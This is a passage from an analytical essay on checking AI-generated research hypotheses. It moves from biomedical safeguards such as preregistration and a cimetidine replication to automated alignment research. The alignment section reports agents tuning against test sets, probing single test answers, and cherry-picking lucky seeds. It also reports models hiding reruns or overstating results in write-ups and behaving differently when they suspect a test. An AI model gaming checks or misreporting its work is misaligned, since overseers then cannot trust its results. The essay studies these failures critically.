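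The guarantee also applies to only one hypothesis at a time. If 50 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, a system with 60% power and a 10% false-positive rate will accept 30 true ones and 95 false ones, so only 24% of the hypotheses it accepts will be true. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest stricter thresholds for long lists, but they didn't test those thresholds. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* adds that no correction works if the model was trained on the test data.

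Fa and Culjak see POPPER as progress because an agent can now refute a claim as easily as support it. They want reviewers to use agents to try to refute the main claim of each submitted paper. But they note that POPPER has only reanalysed existing data, and that ruling out competing explanations often takes a new experiment.

### Committing to a prediction before the experiment

A new experiment can test the effect of A on C directly, so it doesn't depend on the A–B and B–C links. Randomly assigning A removes confounding, but researchers can still wait until they see the results to choose which outcome to report and how to analyse it. Preregistration removes much of that freedom, because researchers publish the hypothesis, sample size and analysis plan before they collect data.

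Blind prediction adds two safeguards. The system makes its prediction before anyone has measured the outcome, which also means the result can't have been in its training data. The people measuring the outcome don't know what the system predicted or which samples received the treatment. Suppose a system predicts whether each of 20 drugs will raise or lower a gene's activity, and gets 15 right. If rises and falls are equally common, random guessing would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time.

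Neither safeguard can fix a badly designed study. Researchers could preregister another observational study of estrogen, follow the plan exactly and get the same confounded result.

### Cimetidine for lung cancer

One computer-generated hypothesis has had a preregistered replication. In 2011, Sirota and colleagues compared how 100 diseases and 164 drugs change gene activity. Kandela and Zervantonakis explain that each drug-disease pair received a similarity score, with a score near −1 meaning that the drug's pattern was the opposite of the disease's. Such a drug might reverse the disease. The method predicted that cimetidine, an ulcer drug, would help against lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, but not against kidney cancer. Experiments in mice agreed with both predictions.

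For the replication, Kandela and Zervantonakis fixed the main analysis in advance and planned for at least 12 mice per main group, enough for about 82% power if the effect was as large as in the original study. Kandela, Aird and Iorns (2017) reported the results in *Replication Study*. Growth is the tumour's volume on day 11 divided by its starting volume.

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
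| Lung tumours, untreated | 3.3 | 3.29 |
| Lung tumours, cimetidine | 2.3 | 2.37 |
| Kidney tumours, untreated | 2.1 | 2.96 |
| Kidney tumours, cimetidine | 2.0 | 3.37 |
| Standardized effect on lung tumours (95% confidence interval) | 1.36 (0.06 to 2.60) | 0.93 (0.12 to 1.72) |

Cimetidine reduced the growth of lung tumours by nearly the same amount as before and did not help against kidney tumours. But tumour sizes varied more than the researchers expected. The p-value for lung tumours rose from 0.035 to 0.105 after the planned correction for three comparisons, so the result was not statistically significant. If the true standardized effect is 0.93, a study of this size would find a significant result only about 45% of the time.

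Combining both studies gives an effect of 1.04 (p = 0.0043), but this includes the original result, which might not have been published if it had been negative. The replication's uncorrected p-value converts to an e-value of only 2.7. Kandela and colleagues also weighed the tumours at the end, which the original researchers had not reported doing, and found no significant effect of cimetidine. The experiment was not blinded, so the people measuring the tumours could have known which mice had received the drug.

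Dang (2017), in *Mixed outcomes for computational predictions*, points out that the original effect was modest, a reduction of about 30% that was significant only on the last day. The replication makes it somewhat more likely that the drug affects these tumours in mice, but doesn't establish that it does. It is also only one test, in one lung cancer cell line, of a method that scored up to 16,400 drug-disease pairs, so we can't use it to estimate how often the method is right.

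### Which check catches which error

The table combines these tests with the checks on published evidence and the comparisons against shuffled networks and random genes described earlier. They are listed roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| E-value | Associations that a modest confounder could explain | Several confounders acting together, biased measurements |
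| Tracing citations and counting datasets | Citation artifacts, one dataset counted many times | Confounding, unpublished null results |
| Searching registries and collections of null results | Publication bias, switched outcomes | Experiments that nobody recorded |
| Shuffled networks and random genes | Attention bias, patterns that many genes share | Confounding specific to the pair |
| Mendelian randomization | Confounding, reverse causation | Variants that affect the disease by another route |
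| Negative controls | Biases that the control shares with the real outcome | Biases that the control doesn't share |
| Sequential falsification | Lucky results from repeatedly testing one hypothesis | Irrelevant implications, shared confounders |
| Preregistration and blind prediction | Selective analysis and reporting, leakage, observers' expectations | Flaws in the planned design |
| Randomized experiment on A and C | Confounding, chains that fail between A and C | Different effects at other ages or doses, or in other species |

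## What this means for automating alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Some researchers measure problems, such as how often a model lies, and others look for training methods that reduce them. Researchers in the subfield of interpretability try to work out what a model computes internally.

Companies that build AI want AI to do much of the work of alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their team at Anthropic has far more promising ideas than people to try them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives a more urgent reason in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* If AI starts to speed up the work of making AI more capable while safety still depends on "slow, scarce humans", those humans may not have enough time.

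An automated researcher would take many of its hypotheses from published alignment papers, so it matters whether those papers are a better or worse source than the biomedical literature.

### Cheap experiments and a thin literature

Researchers can rerun many alignment experiments as code, which is a big advantage over biomedicine. Training a small model took between half an hour and two hours in two of Anthropic's projects, while the trial of estrogen and dementia took about four years.

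Confounding is also easier to remove than in medicine, because a researcher can copy a model but not a patient. The researcher can train one copy with a new method and the other without it, then ask both the same questions. This is a controlled experiment, so it doesn't require E-values or genetic variants. The advantage disappears when a paper compares 20 existing chatbots, because they differ in size, training data and developer as well as in the property being studied.

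The alignment literature is worse in other ways. Carlsmith points out that the field is young, with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. Much of its research appears in preprints and blog posts. Nobody seems to have tried to replicate a broad sample of alignment findings, as the SCORE project did in the social sciences, so we don't know how often they replicate. Wen and colleagues add that researchers typically leave promising ideas that failed out of their papers.

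The same word can also refer to different measurements. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) defines deception as a model, when pressured, stating something it knows to be false. Another team might count a model as deceptive if it hides its goal in a game. A knowledge graph would probably treat both as one concept, and could then join two links that have little to do with each other.

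Finally, the most important claims are about systems that don't exist yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that nobody can safely put a very advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to study proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge how relevant the results are. Biomedicine has a similar gap between mice and patients, but doctors can eventually run a trial on patients.

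Checking a link in the alignment literature takes fewer resources than checking one in biology, but there is less reason to trust the alignment link before someone has checked it.

### A chain from a training method to a harmful behaviour

Suppose one paper reports that training a model on users' ratings (A) makes it more sycophantic (B), meaning that it agrees more with users' mistaken beliefs, and another paper compares 20 models and reports that the more sycophantic ones are more likely to hide their own errors (C). An AI scientist system using the ABC model would propose that training on ratings makes models hide their errors. This hypothesis is plausible, and it would matter to any company that trains on ratings.

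The link from B to C could come from a shared benchmark. Suppose the second paper measured both traits with the same multiple-choice questions, and some models tend to pick whichever answer the user's message mentions. If this habit accounts for a share s of the variation in each score, and the rest of the variation is unrelated, then

correlation of the two scores = √(s for B × s for C)

With both shares at 40%, the scores correlate at 0.4 even if sycophancy is unrelated to hiding errors. Training on ratings could also strengthen the habit, which would raise the first paper's sycophancy score without making the model more sycophantic in conversation.

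The link from A to B could be a false positive whose accompanying null runs were never published. If training on ratings has no effect, and a researcher tries ten versions of the experiment at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one positive result is about 40%. With 50 versions it is 92%. Few biologists could run 50 versions of an experiment, but a researcher with a small model could do so in a few days, which makes false results easier to produce but also easier to check.

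Either link could also be spurious if models behave better when they suspect a test. Suppose a model hides its errors 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't, and that training on ratings changes neither rate but makes the model worse at recognising tests. The model would then hide more errors in tests after training.

| | Share of tests the model recognises | Hides errors in tests | Hides errors in ordinary use |
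|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 80% | 5.6% | 20% |
| After training on ratings | 40% | 12.8% | 20% |

The training seems to have more than doubled the behaviour, although nothing has changed for users. A method that made the model better at recognising tests would look like a safety improvement for the same reason. Comparisons between models have the same problem, because a model that recognises most tests will score well on both sycophancy and hiding errors, which makes the two scores correlate.

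A researcher could skip the chain and measure the effect of A on C directly. One design would take three families of models and train each with and without user ratings, using five random seeds (numbers that fix a training run's random choices, such as the order of the examples). That makes 30 runs, or 60 hours of training at two hours each. Asking one pair of models 10,000 questions would be a poor substitute, because it would show precisely how those two models differ but not whether the ratings or the seeds caused the difference.

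The 30 runs would account for lucky results and habits peculiar to one model family, but not for models recognising that they are being tested, since this might happen in all 30.

### A method that faded at production scale

One of Wen and colleagues' own results shows how a published alignment finding can weaken when researchers try it elsewhere. They studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The measure of success is

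performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a score of 0.5 means the student trained on the teacher's labels is right 70% of the time.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

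Part of that success may not be real. The agents could submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked, and some exploited this. They trained the same model with many seeds, kept the luckiest one, and used it to train the next generation. They also changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring let the agents tune against the test set.

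They therefore tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, allowing changes only to settings. Both methods worked on mathematics, but the second-choice method failed on coding, probably because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. The best method worked on coding too.

The hardest test was on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It used a method that had scored 0.78 on the original task. The method uses the strong model's confidence to estimate how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be wrong, then corrects the labels accordingly. Its best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

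Wen and colleagues suspect that the larger model's guesses weren't good enough because they asked it only for a one-word choice between A and B. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after the result, like the critical window for estrogen, and they didn't test it. They also tried only one method at this scale. The original finding still stands for the small models and data that produced it. The failure weakens the broader claim that the method helps to supervise strong models, which is the claim a knowledge graph would probably record.

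The experiment also shows why agreement between agents can mean little. When the nine agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. Giving each agent a different starting direction prevented this and produced better scores.

### Fixes for ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues designed their later experiment to make such tricks harder. They asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information, in small models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier papers, proposed training methods and tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once.

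On each benchmark, a method was scored by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents couldn't succeed by exploiting one badly designed test. Agents also had to write a short paper describing each method before seeing its results, and the system locked the text so they couldn't reword the hypothesis afterwards.

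On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. If the methods did nothing, this would happen about 1 time in 1,000. The improvements also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and on almost every comparison in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the results did not generalise, which supports the worry about links that depend on one benchmark.

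This is good evidence that agents can find methods that work beyond the tests they trained against. The comparison with humans is less convincing. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 alignment researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, and each score had random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would overstate that method's quality by about 8 points.

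According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six researchers, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating in about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts in 39 (2.4%). The company is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because the model still tends to mention plans to cheat in its reasoning. But the same model was doing the research, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that it doesn't classify as cheating.

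A further test went better than the earlier attempt with Sonnet 4. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. Their best method closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

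The agents mostly refined existing ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A bias towards popular methods does little harm here, because a method that doesn't work gets a low score within the hour, but it would do more harm on a question with no score.

### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions of that kind. These were the central questions of two papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them, which is close to alignment. The other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a certain kind of model was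 built for.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate funds for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would any submission. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, so both were clear rejections.

Many of the faults were unrelated to spurious findings. The agents wrote dense prose, exceeded the page limit and left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. But they did all of the engineering without help, which most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected.

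The agents' more relevant fault was treating weak null results as discoveries. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the human authors' own, but rejected them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the paper on detecting changed data, the agent tried six signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this inference "a huge leap". Even if the six signals had been a random sample of possible signals and every test had been perfect, the 95% confidence interval for the share of signals that work would still extend to 46%.

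Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in many other situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The persona agent trained a model only on the style of such answers and found no broad effect. This null result is worth following up, but given how the agents handled other null results, it should count as a hypothesis for now.

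Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it. But the agents gave too much weight to favourable reviews, the same mistake people make when they cite papers selectively. They sent their drafts to several automated reviewers, and the most lenient one recommended acceptance. Both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports, although their own reviewing agent never accepted a draft.

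Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The core team also discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, and the team released the reviews so others can judge them.

### Rediscovering a training method

The research group Epoch AI ran a test with a more definite answer, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. The standard to beat was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

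Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. The figure was 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from outside the task's rules.

Both models overstated their results. They ran nearly identical training several times and kept the best results, which can make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own. Both also made the methods sound newer than they were.

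The inflated scores are spurious findings, produced by the same kind of selection that causes publication bias, but within a single project. The models' failure to invent anything as good as the human method is a limit on their ability, and it wouldn't mislead anyone if they had reported it accurately.

GPT-6 Astra, a later model, scored highest. But its training data probably included the human paper, and it searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation. Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memory. Backtests have the same leakage problem, and so will any test of new models on published alignment results.

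The agents in these studies exaggerated positive results when the task was to raise a score, as in Epoch's test and Wen and colleagues' experiment, but fell back on null results and exaggerated those when the task was to write a paper that would survive criticism. The tasks and models differ too much to be sure, but the direction of the error seems to depend partly on what the task rewards. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes older agents that tried four ideas in machine learning, including AI safety. Three failed, and the agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failure, so asking for a paper doesn't always make agents cautious.

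### A society of 936 agents

The largest study of automated research so far is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv. Maier (2026) summarizes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, shared them on a preprint server and reviewed one another's work. Most of the experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running code. Human operators chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

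Null results are common in this archive, unlike in most published literature. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, whereas 90% of the claims that SCORE sampled from social science papers were statistically significant. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited them just as often. This suggests that incentives can remove much publication bias, at least among agents.

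The agents then misread null results. Maier reports that 68% of the 552 abstracts with a null result treated it as proof of no effect. A null result from a study with low power is very weak evidence against a hypothesis, so a program that learned from these abstracts would risk discarding true hypotheses, whereas the usual problem is accepting false ones.

Some of the positive findings were spurious too. One agent reported high accuracy on a benchmark, then discovered that the benchmark's answers had leaked into its experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that was not statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper. In another case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as if they showed a "collapse" of self-improvement.

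The study also compared ways of catching such errors. One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose referees at first read only the text of each paper. The referees noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Their objection therefore multiplies the odds that a draft is broken by only 1.1 (11 ÷ 10), so it is very weak evidence.

Running the code was much more informative. When the agent editor read the code behind three papers, it found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes, such as a program that looked up the answer key. Another editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

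Lack of originality was a separate failure. On continual learning (how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones), 20% of 125 agent studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark or similar contribution, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because only the human papers had been accepted at leading conferences, which select for novelty.

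Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. Maier's figures support this only in part. On a ten-point scale for rigour, two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers about two points higher than matched human preprints. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results, and papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The ratings also deserve some caution, because in a separate check, all 21 text-only judging set-ups the study tried failed a simple test involving scrambled text.

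### Whether people can judge the results

Carlsmith's case for optimism rests on dividing research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. People judge some research only by whether it improves a number. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. With conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think about it.

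Much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of judging, so Carlsmith expects AI to automate it first. Researchers could then use the extra labour to improve how they judge conceptual work. For example, they could give agents problems with known answers, hide the answers, and test which ways of reviewing the agents' work identify the good solutions.

Anthropic's results fit the first part of this plan. Chen and colleagues argue that their task is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, determines whether a fix works.

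Bowkis and colleagues worry more about cases where no such benchmark exists. They argue that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. Deciding whether an AI is safe involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. Reviewers will therefore miss some of the agents' mistakes, and the developer may release a dangerous system.

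Systematic errors matter because they don't cancel out. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. If the errors are independent, all ten will miss it one time in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same proxy, and each misses the behaviour only when the proxy fails, they will all miss it one time in ten. A report listing ten reassuring studies would look the same in both cases.

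A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* questions Carlsmith's division between empirical and conceptual work. The commenter looked up how quickly brain cells reabsorb certain chemical signals and found very different numbers in different places. Somebody has to think about what each number measures before the data are useful, so normal science also depends heavily on conceptual work.

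Maier reports that the 936 agents were reliable when they checked numbers against outputs, but much less reliable when they interpreted those numbers. Empirical researchers routinely have to decide whether a null result shows that an effect is absent, and the agents got this wrong in most of the abstracts where it came up. Carlsmith's optimism therefore seems better supported for tasks with a trustworthy score than for normal science as a whole.

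Using AI to review AI may not solve this problem. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft. Both final papers deserved rejection, so the result doesn't show whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. The referees' objections to corrected drafts suggest that indiscriminate rejection is a real possibility.

Carlsmith agrees that success is far from certain and depends, among other things, on preventing AIs from deliberately sabotaging the research and on developers allowing enough time for it. Carlsmith also notes that other fields have trouble evaluating research, so companies will have commercial reasons to work on the problem. That helps somewhat, but a company can sell a drug-discovery tool that is wrong most of the time, because experiments catch many of the errors, while a safety assessment of a very powerful system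 might not be tested until it fails.

### Checks that carry over

Most of the checks developed for biomedicine have an easier version in alignment research. The most useful is to retrain a winning method with new seeds and report only the new runs, which removes the bias from having picked the best result among many. If a useless method is equally likely to score above or below the baseline, it will beat the baseline in all five of five new runs only about 3% of the time. Repeating the runs on other model families would show whether the method depends on the quirks of one family.

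A held-out benchmark is no longer a fair test of a method once researchers have used it to select that method. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which method to test further, so they relied instead on Petri, which they had not used to choose anything. A researcher who wants to know whether "deception" has really fallen should also pick a final test whose format and judge differ from those of the earlier tests, so that the result can't come from a habit specific to one format.

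Alignment researchers can also recover null results that biologists lose. Wen and colleagues point out that automated researchers record every dead end by default. If laboratories published these logs, a reader could see whether a positive result was one of two attempts or one of 200. The archive of the 936 agents is public, including code, data, reviews and chat logs, and Anthropic has released the software that ran its agents. Companies will probably be reluctant to publish theirs, since a full log would show competitors what the company had tried.

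Researchers could easily add a negative control by giving a copy of the model the same amount of training on unrelated text. If that copy also becomes less deceptive, the improvement may come from additional training in general rather than from the method.

Reviewers should run the code whenever they can. The results from the agents' journal suggest that an automated critic that only reads a paper adds very little, but that testing objections can show which ones overturn the main conclusion. About half of the major objections overturned it.

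None of these checks shows whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because hiding it from capable models is becoming infeasible. Repeating a test with more seeds doesn't help if every copy of the model recognises the test, just as 14 observational studies of estrogen could share one confounder. Researchers would need to compare how models behave in tests and in ordinary use, which is possible for common faults such as sycophancy but much harder for rare and dangerous ones.

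Claims about future systems need a different kind of test. Before a company trains its next model, researchers could publish what their findings on current models predict about it, including the direction and size of each effect. With 100 predictions, they could estimate the share that come true, give or take about ten percentage points. Repeating this for each new generation of models would show which kinds of alignment finding tend to hold in more capable systems.
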